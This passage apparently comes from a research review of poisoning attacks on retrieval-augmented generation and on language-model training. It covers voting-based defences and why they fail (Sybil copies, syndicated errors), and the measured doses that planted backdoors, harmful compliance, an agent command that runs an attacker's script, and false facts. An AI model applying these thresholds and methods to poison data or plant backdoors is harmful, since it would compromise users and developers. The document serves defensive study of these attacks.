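RobustRAG's attack success rate on Natural Questions is close to the 12% its developers measured for the keyword variant, so the result seems reliable. The newer defences lower the attack success rate further, but on Natural Questions they also answer fewer questions correctly. PRA-RAG's 3% attack success rate on HotpotQA looks less impressive given its 37% accuracy, since most of the questions the attacker failed to capture still got a wrong answer or none.

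RAGSentinel took about one second per question, compared with half a second for ordinary RAG and about three for RobustRAG. On the hardware that Tan and colleagues used, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds and RobustRAG took 26 or 27. But the number of combinations PRA-RAG uses grows quickly with the number of passages. With 16 passages there are 560 combinations, and the time on Natural Questions rose to 68 seconds. Randomly sampling 200 combinations cut this to 11 seconds with little loss of protection.

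Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how RAGSentinel works but could not use its encoder. These attackers raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to at most 11%. It is an open question how well the defence would work against attackers who can use the encoder, and the default encoder is publicly available.

### Voting inside the retriever

A system can also apply a majority rule earlier, when it decides which documents to retrieve. RAGPart, one of two such defences by Pathmanathan and colleagues, splits every document into fragments and embeds each fragment separately. Five fragments give ten combinations of three. For each combination, RAGPart averages the three embeddings and ranks the whole collection by the result. The model then receives the documents that appear most often across the ten lists.

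This works because a fragment's embedding usually resembles that of the whole document, while text that an attacker adds to raise the document's rank may sit in only one or two fragments. Averaging the fragments' embeddings dilutes the effect of that text. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that a combination misleads the retriever only if it contains at least two manipulated fragments. If two of a document's five fragments are manipulated, three of the ten possible three-fragment combinations contain both, and the other seven outvote them. If three are manipulated, seven combinations contain at least two, and the guarantee fails. The guarantee also requires the ten lists to contain the same documents when there is no attack.

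If one manipulated fragment could mislead the retriever, two would spoil nine of the ten combinations. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the assumption about averaging, which the researchers support with experiments rather than a proof.

Their other defence, RAGMask, retrieves more documents than it needs and, instead of voting, hides a few words of each at a time. If hiding them makes the document much less similar to the question, those words have too much influence on retrieval, so RAGMask deletes them. It then ranks the documents again.

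Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences, RAGPart and RAGMask, on two collections with four retrievers and four kinds of attack. They counted an attack as successful if the retriever returned at least one poisoned document, even if that document would not have changed the answer. Both defences lowered the success rate of every attack. RAGPart lowered it slightly more, but RAGMask was better at keeping useful documents. Filtering out unnatural text would not have been enough. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, and on Natural Questions the most fluent poisoned documents had a perplexity of 74, compared with 143 for clean documents.

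Neither defence needs extra calls to the language model. RAGPart does most of its computation in advance. In an example with a million documents, embedding the fragments separately takes about a sixth of the computation needed to embed every combination as text. RAGMask is slower when answering questions because it has to embed the masked documents again for each one.

RAGPart and RAGMask look for text that makes a document rank higher than its content warrants. If a planted page plainly states the wrong opening year for a bridge, every fragment of the page is relevant to a question about when the bridge opened, so the page contains nothing that either defence is designed to remove.

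## When does voting over retrieved passages fail?

Voting protects an answer only when the honest passages that state it outnumber the planted ones. It also assumes that the honest passages come from independent sources, so that one mistake can't appear in all of them. A system can't check either condition directly, because it has no record of which passages are honest or where their information came from.

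### The attacker holds most of the places

If a system retrieves five passages and an attacker has planted all five, the vote is 5–0 for the false answer. Reading the passages separately doesn't help, because none of them is legitimate.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran two defences on the same saved contexts of five passages, with one or five PoisonedRAG texts planted per question. The first was a version of RobustRAG's keyword voting. The second, TrustRAG, clusters the retrieved passages and removes those that conflict with the model's own knowledge or with other passages. A second language model judged whether each response endorsed the false answer.

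| Question set | Planted passages | Keyword voting, false answer endorsed | TrustRAG, false answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 38% | 11% |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 71% | 10% |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 23% | 9% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 57% | 3% |

TrustRAG remained effective, probably because it can fall back on what the model learned in training, which the planted passages don't change. Detectors that look for unusual retrieval scores failed when there were more planted passages. One detector caught 59 of 60 responses containing the false answer when there was one planted passage but none when there were five, presumably because a planted passage's score stands out only among the scores of passages that weren't planted.

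### Few honest passages contain the answer

Most uncontaminated passages contribute no vote because they don't contain an answer. Shen and colleagues found that the correct answer appeared word for word in only 31% of the passages retrieved for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. These figures are probably somewhat low because the passages were search snippets that often broke off mid-sentence.

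Suppose a share s of the honest passages gives the correct answer and the rest abstain. If r of the k passages are planted and all support the same false answer, the false answer wins when

$$r > s(k-r) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{r}{k} > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

Planted passages can win the vote as a small minority of the context when few honest passages give the answer. If every honest passage gives the answer, planted passages must make up more than half of the context to win. If only 31% do, the threshold falls to 24%, and if 19% do, it falls to 16%. With ten passages, an attacker would need three planted passages in the 31% case and two in the 19% case. These figures assume that planted passages displace answering and abstaining passages in proportion to their numbers.

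### One attacker uses many names

An attacker can publish one claim on many sites, and a vote over passages counts each copy as independent evidence. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Removing duplicates stops it only if the copies look alike.

In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) used contexts of ten passages, of which six were planted, two supported the correct answer, and two were filler. In one version the planted passages were nearly identical, and in the other they made the same claim in different words. A filter that measured shared words caught all of the nearly identical groups and none of the reworded ones.

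A filter based on embeddings caught 86% of the varied groups, but it also flagged 1.8% of honest pairs on the same topic. Ten passages form 45 pairs, so ten honest passages on one topic would produce about 0.8 false matches on average. A more sensitive setting caught 99% of the varied groups but flagged 12% of honest pairs, which would produce more than five false matches among the same ten passages.

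The varied wording also made the attack more effective. When the model Qwen2.5-72B read all ten passages together, it gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions with identical copies and 22.8% with varied ones. It gave the correct answer to only 16% and 19% respectively, so the identical copies reduced accuracy about as much but rarely produced the attacker's answer. Lee and Kim counted only exact matches, which lowers all these figures. A plain vote over separate readings might well have done worse, since six planted passages outvote two honest ones.

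Extra names are cheap, as the $14 purchase by Liu and colleagues showed.

### Honest pages copy the same error

Suppose a news agency wrongly reports that a bridge opened in 1938, and four newspapers reprint the story. Two local historians, working separately, give 1932. If the system retrieves the four reprints and the two histories, 1938 wins the vote 4–2. An attacker who deceives the agency gets four votes from one false item.

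Copying like this is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy in another outlet. Most of the copies were agency stories, syndicated pieces or articles shared between newspapers with the same owner. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many copies.

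They also tested whether four models would accept false claims about invented people, whom the models knew nothing about. The table gives the share of false claims accepted.

| Reports shown to the model | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
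| The same, with a note that all three reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The two smaller models accepted the claim much more often when the same text was attributed to three outlets instead of one, and the note made no significant difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note every time. These models were judging a claim rather than counting votes, but the result suggests that letting a model weigh the passages does not reliably solve the problem of copied sources.

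### No single passage answers the question

Voting can fail when a question can only be answered by combining passages. For example, the question may be which of two bridges opened first, with each bridge's opening date in a different passage. A model that reads the passages separately can't answer from either one, so it abstains on both. A single planted passage that names the wrong bridge then provides the only vote.

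RobustRAG has this weakness even without an attack. In tests by Quan and colleagues on three models, it lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points on Natural Questions and by 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA's multi-passage questions.

Dahal and Xiong describe an attack that uses the same kind of reasoning. The planted passage leads to the false answer only when the model combines it with an honest one. Reading passages separately should block this attack, but it also stops the model from combining honest passages. Reading them in groups would let the model combine honest passages again, but it would also allow the attack.

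### What the remedies cost

**Voting by source.** The system can give each original source one vote, however many pages repeat it. In the news agency example, the four reprints then share one vote, so 1932 wins 2–1. A grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a model to trace each cited page to its "evidence root", the original source of its support. Two reporters who independently gather facts about the same event count as two roots.

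It is hard to identify which passages come from the same original source. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and gave phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. Its acceptance rate for false claims, previously between 57% and 67%, fell to 9% for plain copies, 14% for reworded copies and 34% for reworded copies with invented details. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

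Their method for finding reworded copies checks whether a later report names people, places or organisations that an earlier one doesn't. It recognised only 17% of real articles that were derived from a shared source. They regard sources that collude without copying each other as an unsolved problem.

*GuardRAG* (2026), a defence that removes suspicious clusters of passages, can make the opposite error and mistake close agreement between honest passages for collusion. It is also weaker when only a few planted passages are retrieved. There is little research on tracing sources. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counted 64 papers mainly about attacks and only four mainly about protecting the collection or tracing bad answers back to it.

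**Weighting by rank or reputation.** Suppose six honest passages support 1932, and the system gives the one from an encyclopaedia a weight of 5 and every other passage a weight of 1. An attacker who can publish only on unknown sites needs eleven passages to win, instead of seven without weights. But an attacker who can edit the encyclopaedia needs that edit and one more passage to win 6–5. Without weights, the same attacker would need the edit and five more passages.

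Weighting votes by reputation therefore shifts the attacker's target to the pages the system gives the most weight. That helps if those pages are hard to alter. But the deep-research agents described earlier kept returning to forum threads that anyone could add to, and a high rank would have given those threads extra weight.

**Retrieving more passages.** If 31% of honest passages give the answer, retrieving twenty passages instead of ten raises the number an attacker must plant from three to five. This assumes the extra passages contain the answer as often as the first ten, which is unlikely because they rank lower. Each extra passage must also be read separately. Quan and colleagues varied the number of passages from 8 to 18, one of which was planted. The attack success rate against RAGSentinel, their embedding-based defence, fell from 5% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 8% to 2% on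 HotpotQA.

**Abstaining when the margin is small.** A system can tolerate one planted passage by answering only when the leading answer is ahead by at least three votes. It then never answers a question that only two passages support. If three passages support the answer, one planted passage can make the vote 3–1, which stops the system from answering even though the attacker has not captured it. Tan and colleagues note that a system could cut the attack success rate simply by refusing every question, so they also require a minimum accuracy.

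### Defences that do not vote

Like TrustRAG, AstuteRAG checks the retrieved passages against the model's stored knowledge. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), it keeps the model's own accounts separate from the passages, groups compatible claims and resolves disagreements with the sources still labelled. But several accounts written by one model may repeat the same memorised error, so they are not independent evidence.

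Stored knowledge is also least useful for recent events, which are a main reason to use retrieval. In tests by Shen and colleagues, AstuteRAG lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on the news questions in RealtimeQA from 64% to 43% without any attack. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, a prompt injection in the top passage cut AstuteRAG's accuracy from 66% to 3%, but RobustRAG's only from 65% to 61%.

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, instead compare the model's answer with the answers it gives when each passage is left out. They compute a score for each passage:

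$$A_i = (1-s_i) + \lambda\,[\Delta H_i]_+$$

s_i is the similarity between the answers with and without passage i, and ΔH_i is how much less uncertain the model becomes when passage i is removed. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, and λ, set to 0.5, controls how much the drop in uncertainty counts. RAGuard removes the passage with the highest score and generates the answer again.

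On Natural Questions with 10% of the data poisoned, this method cut the attack success rate from 10.1% to zero. The original rate was low, though, and each condition had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack. With five passages, the method needs six model calls instead of one. It can also remove an honest passage when no other passage has the answer.

The main weakness is that two planted passages making the same claim both get low scores, as in the earlier example. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and propose removing passages one after another, but they tested at most one planted passage per question. Their results therefore support a capture threshold above one planted passage, but don't show whether two would be enough.

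### Comparing defences on the same attacks

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five defences against the same five single-document attacks, with five passages in the context. The table shows attack success rates averaged over six models.

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 73% | 63% |
| Paraphrase, which rewords the question | 65% | 73% | 55% |
| TrustRAG | 51% | 61% | 46% |
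| InstructRAG, which tells the model to be sceptical | 36% | 43% | 35% |
| AstuteRAG | 37% | 40% | 33% |
| RobustRAG | 15% | 30% | 11% |

Voting did best on average, but the attacks succeeded about twice as often on HotpotQA as on Natural Questions. AstuteRAG's results depended heavily on the model. With GPT-5.2, the attacks succeeded against it 8% of the time on average, compared with 21% for RobustRAG, but with GPT-5-mini they succeeded 58% of the time.

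TrustRAG's poor results may be partly due to the scoring, since Zhurekbay and colleagues count any response that contains the false answer. Dahal and Xiong tested TrustRAG and an undefended system on HotpotQA with one planted passage, and for each system 60 of 100 responses contained the false answer. When a model judged whether the responses endorsed the false answer, the count was 11 for TrustRAG and 35 for the undefended system. Many of TrustRAG's responses mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it.

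The same comparison casts doubt on whether sceptical instructions help. On HotpotQA, a prompt urging caution about unreliable evidence raised endorsement of the false answer from 35% to 61%, whereas InstructRAG's instructions lowered attack success in the table.

### Attackers who know the defence

None of the attacks in the table was designed to get past a particular defence, and *TriShieldRAG* (2026) shows how much that can matter. One layer of its defence looked for passages that repeat the user's question word for word, and an attacker who knew this rule got past it by leaving the question out.

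Other defences survived somewhat harder tests. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that its defence, a different system also named RAGuard, remained effective when GPT-4 or human writers reworded the planted texts. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), attackers who tried to evade RAGDefender succeeded as little as 5% of the time, compared with 76% against RobustRAG.

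RobustRAG's certificates cover only questions with a large enough honest lead, so the 76% is consistent with them. Defences that look for suspicious text or unusual embeddings have no such guarantee against a new style of attack.

### How far voting raises the capture threshold

Voting raises the threshold when several honest passages independently state the answer. The table gives the number of planted passages needed to win a vote among ten passages if the other honest passages give no answer. The lower number applies when planted passages displace those that state the answer, and the higher number applies when they first displace those that give no answer.

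| Honest passages with the answer | Planted passages needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1–2 |
| 2 | 2–3 |
| 3 | 2–4 |
| 6 | 4–6 |
| 10 | 6 |

At the rates Shen and colleagues measured, two or three passages in ten typically contain the answer. Voting then raises the number of planted passages an attacker needs from one to between two and four. If some of the honest passages take their facts from a common source, getting a false claim into that source can require fewer false items than the table indicates.

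The gain also depends on the success rate the attacker wants. In the tests by Zhurekbay and colleagues, one planted passage never captured RobustRAG on more than 44% of a question set, so an attacker who wanted 50% would have needed more passages or a better attack. But one passage succeeded 19% of the time on average, which is enough for an attacker who needs only 10%.

Voting doesn't help when the attacker controls most of the retrieved passages, when no uncontaminated passage states the answer, or when the answer has to be pieced together from several passages. In the last two cases, a single planted passage can determine the result by being the only one that gives an answer.

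## How many poisoned examples have captured language models in experiments?

A model learns from everything in its training data, so a poisoned example does not have to rank highly or win a vote. But it is one example among millions, and later training can overwrite what the model learned from it. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, more than most attackers could get into a dataset. Souly and colleagues therefore used a fixed number of poisoned documents instead of a percentage.

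### Gibberish after a trigger

The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, three with 250 and three with 500.

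To measure how strongly the trigger produced gibberish, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary texts with and without it, and compared the perplexity of the results:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Here T is the number of tokens generated, and p is the probability of each token given those before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger counted as a successful attack, because the text is then noticeably degraded.

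At every model size, the attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200. For this backdoor and this way of writing the documents, the threshold therefore lies between 101 and 250 documents for all the models, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Charts published by Anthropic narrow the range a little. Models due to receive 500 documents began to produce gibberish after seeing roughly 100 to 250 of them, about the same number as models due to receive 250. Doubling the number of documents therefore made the backdoor appear earlier in training, but not much stronger. By the end of training, the increase was about 355 to 460 with 500 documents and about 240 to 500 with 250.

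These figures are averages over prompts, not attack success rates. An average increase of 200 could mean fairly random text after every prompt, or extremely random text after some prompts and normal text after others.

### Packing, order and fading

Souly and colleagues also tested whether it matters how the poison is spread through the data. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from halfway through its original training, and planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and poisoned examples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch.

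For a given number of poisoned examples, the spacing between poisoned batches made little difference. The attack needed more poisoned examples when each poisoned batch contained more of them. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because the model has to take a certain number of update steps on poisoned data. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so even at the lowest density tested, each poisoned batch contained about 100 poisoned examples. An attacker whose documents are scattered across the web would rarely get two into the same batch.

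When training continued on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been arranged. The researchers tested only three arrangements this way and drew no conclusion about which one makes the backdoor last longest.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues backdoored GPT-3.5-turbo models with 90 or 180 examples, then trained them to answer German questions in English. About 100 of these new examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. With 2,000 examples, Pythia's rate fell almost to zero. This test favoured the developer, because the new examples targeted the same behaviour the attacker had planted. Still, the 250-document result applies to models fresh from pretraining, and the experiments do not show that such a backdoor would survive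 in a finished assistant.

### Dozens of examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning took fewer poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo the backdoor that makes it switch to German, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time.

The number depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model's weights. With 1,000 examples in total, the attack needed 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. A developer's choice of learning rate can therefore change the number of poisoned examples needed more than fourfold.

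A second backdoor made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. One Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none of those without it. Across the Llama runs, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn the same behaviour, possibly because OpenAI's service uses a different training method.

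But the researchers increased the clean data only by adding harmless instructions. In every dataset for this backdoor, half of the harmful requests were poisoned examples, with the trigger and a harmful answer, and the other half were clean examples, with no trigger and a refusal. A company's safety training may contain thousands of refusals, and these runs do not show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to overcome them.

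The order of the data mattered more here than in pretraining. Mixing the poison evenly through the data worked best. Putting it all at the start mostly failed because the clean training that followed removed the backdoor. When the poison came at the end, 100 examples worked well but 20 did not, and even 100 were ineffective if the learning rate was already small.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

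In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in agents that write commands for a computer's terminal. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. This is more dangerous than making a model produce gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance.

Hu and colleagues pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent using only clean data, through fine-tuning on instructions and terminal commands, then training on human preferences about safety, and finally reinforcement learning on terminal tasks.

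They compared two triggers. One is a rare string, which the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The other is any file path that contains a particular company's name, which can occur naturally on that company's machines. They gave the agent each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times. The table shows how often the agent issued the command in a single try, and how often it did so at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs.

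| Weights | Path trigger, single try | Path trigger, 32 tries | Rare string, single try | Rare string, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Counting over 32 tries makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances and needs only one success, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on a single try. The successes also cluster on certain prompts. In one run with the rare string, the largest agent issued the command in 4.0% of single tries. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, about 73% of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 20% did.

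Results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. For the middle-sized model with the path trigger, the 32-try rate ranged from 24% to 84%. Results also depended on how the attacker wrote the poisoned documents. At the same dose, a second style reached only 3.2% on the largest model with the path trigger. Unpoisoned models never issued the command.

The three clean stages did not remove the backdoor. The largest agent's 32-try rate with the path trigger was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

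The attack on the largest model nearly disappeared when Hu and colleagues trained it once at each of two lower doses, using the rare string as the trigger. With 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the tokens, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 0.8% of prompts, and in 0.04% of single tries. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005%, the rates were 1.4% and 0.07%, a slight rise that is probably noise. The attack worked far better in one run of the middle-sized model, with 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller training set of 40 billion tokens. That agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.8% of prompts, well above the 4.0% average for its size at the full dose, so single runs like these are only a rough guide. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes and both triggers.

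The path trigger is more worrying, but Hu and colleagues tested it on the largest model only with 250 documents and with the full dose, which works out to about 500,000. The threshold could lie almost anywhere in between.

### Do harder behaviours need more poison?

The full dose in the agent experiment was about 100 million tokens, some 240 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. Comparing document counts (500,000 and 250) exaggerates the gap, because the agent experiment's documents were shorter, averaging about 200 tokens rather than 1,680.

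The same difference makes the failure with 250 documents less informative than it looks, since those documents came to only about 50,000 tokens. The run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, is a fairer comparison. In that run, the agent issued the command in fewer than one in a thousand tries, whereas slightly fewer poisoned tokens made models of up to 13 billion weights produce gibberish.

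This suggests that the command is much harder to plant, but the experiments differ in other ways. Any random text counts as gibberish, while the command has to contain one exact address. Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish during pretraining, while the agent's backdoor had to last through three more stages of training. That extra training could account for much of the gap, given how quickly further training weakened the switch to German. Separating the two explanations would require putting both behaviours through the same training at the same doses.

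The same share of poison might also do more damage in frontier models. At the full dose, the agent's backdoor grew stronger with model size, and frontier models have far more than 4 billion weights. Hu and colleagues expect this effect but have not tested it.

### False claims without a trigger

Some attackers want a false claim to appear in answers to ordinary questions, with no trigger. This should be harder than planting a backdoor, because the clean data may contain many true statements on the subject.

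The best-known example is a medical study by Alber, Oermann and colleagues. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation in 2,000 articles, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. This changed the models' behaviour without capturing them, but it could still hurt patients. The poison was easy to produce, since the team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* adds that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks, so ordinary testing might not reveal the damage.

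Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, planted simple falsehoods, such as a wrong capital for France. They further trained eight existing models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion weights, on 1,000 false statements per fact. When asked directly, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases. With 500 statements per fact, two small models still gave the true capital the higher probability in 15 of 33 cases.

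The false fact affected the models' answers much less when they had to use it than when they were asked about it directly. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Compared with training on true statements, training on false ones raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the false capital 99.4% of the time when asked directly, but its answers led to that city in only 2.8% of games.

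Poisoning sometimes lowered accuracy without capturing the answer. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy in the game fell by 26 points, but the false capital accounted for only 10 of them. The other 16 came from cases where a mixture of true and false answers led the rule to a third city.

In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu used real Facebook posts that falsely reported more than 180 arson arrests during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. They put 100 passages into a training set of 256,000 tokens. The posts made up 1.76% of the set, about 18 times the 0.1% share of poison in the main agent experiment. The models then asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training, though most of the prompts did not mention arson.

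Getting a model to maintain a false fact under broader questioning seems to take more text. *Believe It or Not (2025)* reports that a model's behaviour typically starts to fit a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, or one to five million tokens. Implausible facts take more documents, and variety among the documents helps. For one such fact, reducing the number of different documents from 40,000 to 2,000, with the same number of training steps, lowered a measure of belief from 80% to 50%.

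Later training can also weaken a bias that needs no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data with planted opinions that favoured one company over a rival. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to text favouring the attacker's preferred company. For the largest model, poisoning 0.001% of the tokens, or about 520,000 tokens, raised this rate from 52.5% to 63.7%. After clean instruction tuning, the rate fell to 53.6%, only 2.3 points above that of an unpoisoned model.

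In this experiment the larger models generally kept less of the planted bias after instruction tuning, while in the agent experiment the larger models kept more of the backdoor. One plausible reason is that instruction tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions about companies but not how it responds to a specific trigger. Both studies used small models, so neither trend may hold for frontier systems.

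### Poisoned preferences

Developers also train models on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. An attacker can flip the marks so that a harmful answer is marked as better than a refusal whenever the prompt contains a trigger.

One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from the pairs directly by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

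Here y⁺ is the preferred answer to prompt x, y⁻ is the rejected one, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before this stage. β sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A model can therefore learn to rank a harmful answer above a particular refusal and still usually refuse with different wording.

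This may explain a result in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks (2026)*, which poisoned 10% of the preference pairs. Two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but the attack success rate on new prompts rose only to a limited level.

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) had much more success with less poison in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. Flipping 2% of the pairs made a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights comply with every triggered harmful request in the test. The two studies used different models and training settings, so neither study's percentages are a general threshold.

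Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data used before DPO. This set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals. Poisoning 90 of the refusals (2%) gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%, but clean DPO training then reduced it to nearly zero. In the agent experiment, clean DPO training left the backdoor intact. The results probably differed because the preference data taught models to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes the first backdoor but has little to do with the agent backdoor.

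The two stages of poison reinforced each other. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals, about 22 examples, lowered the share of flipped pairs needed for almost complete success from 2% to at most 1%. The effect was stronger with another method, in which a separate reward model learns from the pairs and then scores the main model's answers during training. With that method, flipping 5% of the pairs and poisoning 2% of the refusals each failed alone but worked together. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore conclude that both are safe.

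*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF (2026)* cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues in which an attacker who can only add preference pairs may need to add many.

### How much planted text reaches the training data

All these counts refer to poison that is already in the training data, but most text planted on the web never reaches that stage. Graf and colleagues estimated how much is lost when the text is planted in comments under web pages, using 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of the pages with planted ones, then ran the results through the filters of an open training dataset.

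Comments appeared on 3.4% of pages. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for format, language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the data. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, if every site accepted the attacker's comments. Moderation and spam protection would raise the number.

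However, 250 comments contain much less poisoned text than 250 documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. Matching the 420,000 tokens of the gibberish experiment would take about 8,400 surviving comments, which would require posting more than 200,000 on pages that accept them. It is unclear whether the amount of poison should be measured in documents or tokens, because Souly and colleagues did not vary the length of their documents separately from their number.

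The type of poison matters too. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the poison meant to cause gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted false claims. The gibberish backdoor is the easiest to plant in a model, but it may be one of the easier ones to keep out of the data. Text in advertisements did not get through, because Common Crawl's stored version of the page omits it.

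### Measured thresholds

Four of the pretraining experiments used between 420,000 and one million poisoned tokens. The results were gibberish on command, an 11-point shift in a preference between companies, a 4.8% rise in harmful medical content, and a terminal command in 0.07% of tries. Because these results differ so much, no single number of poisoned examples is the threshold for language models in general.

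The table lists the doses that researchers tried and the main results.

| Study | Behaviour | Poisoned items | Share | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after trigger | 250 documents (100 failed) | 0.00016–0.0035% of tokens at standard data sizes | 600 million to 13 billion weights | Perplexity up by over 200 |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German after trigger | 50–90 examples | 0.05–9% of fine-tuning set | GPT-3.5-turbo | Over 80% success |
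| Souly and colleagues | Harmful compliance after trigger | 100 examples | 10% of fine-tuning set | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96% success |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, path trigger | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% of tokens | Agent, 4 billion weights | 50.9% in one try, 92.7% in 32 |
| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, rare string | About 500,000 documents | 0.1% of tokens | Agent, 4 billion weights | 1.8% in one try, 10.5% in 32 |
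| Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, rare string | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% of tokens | Agent, 4 billion weights | 0.07% in one try, 1.4% in 32 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Harmful compliance after trigger | — | 2% of preference pairs | Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 100% success |
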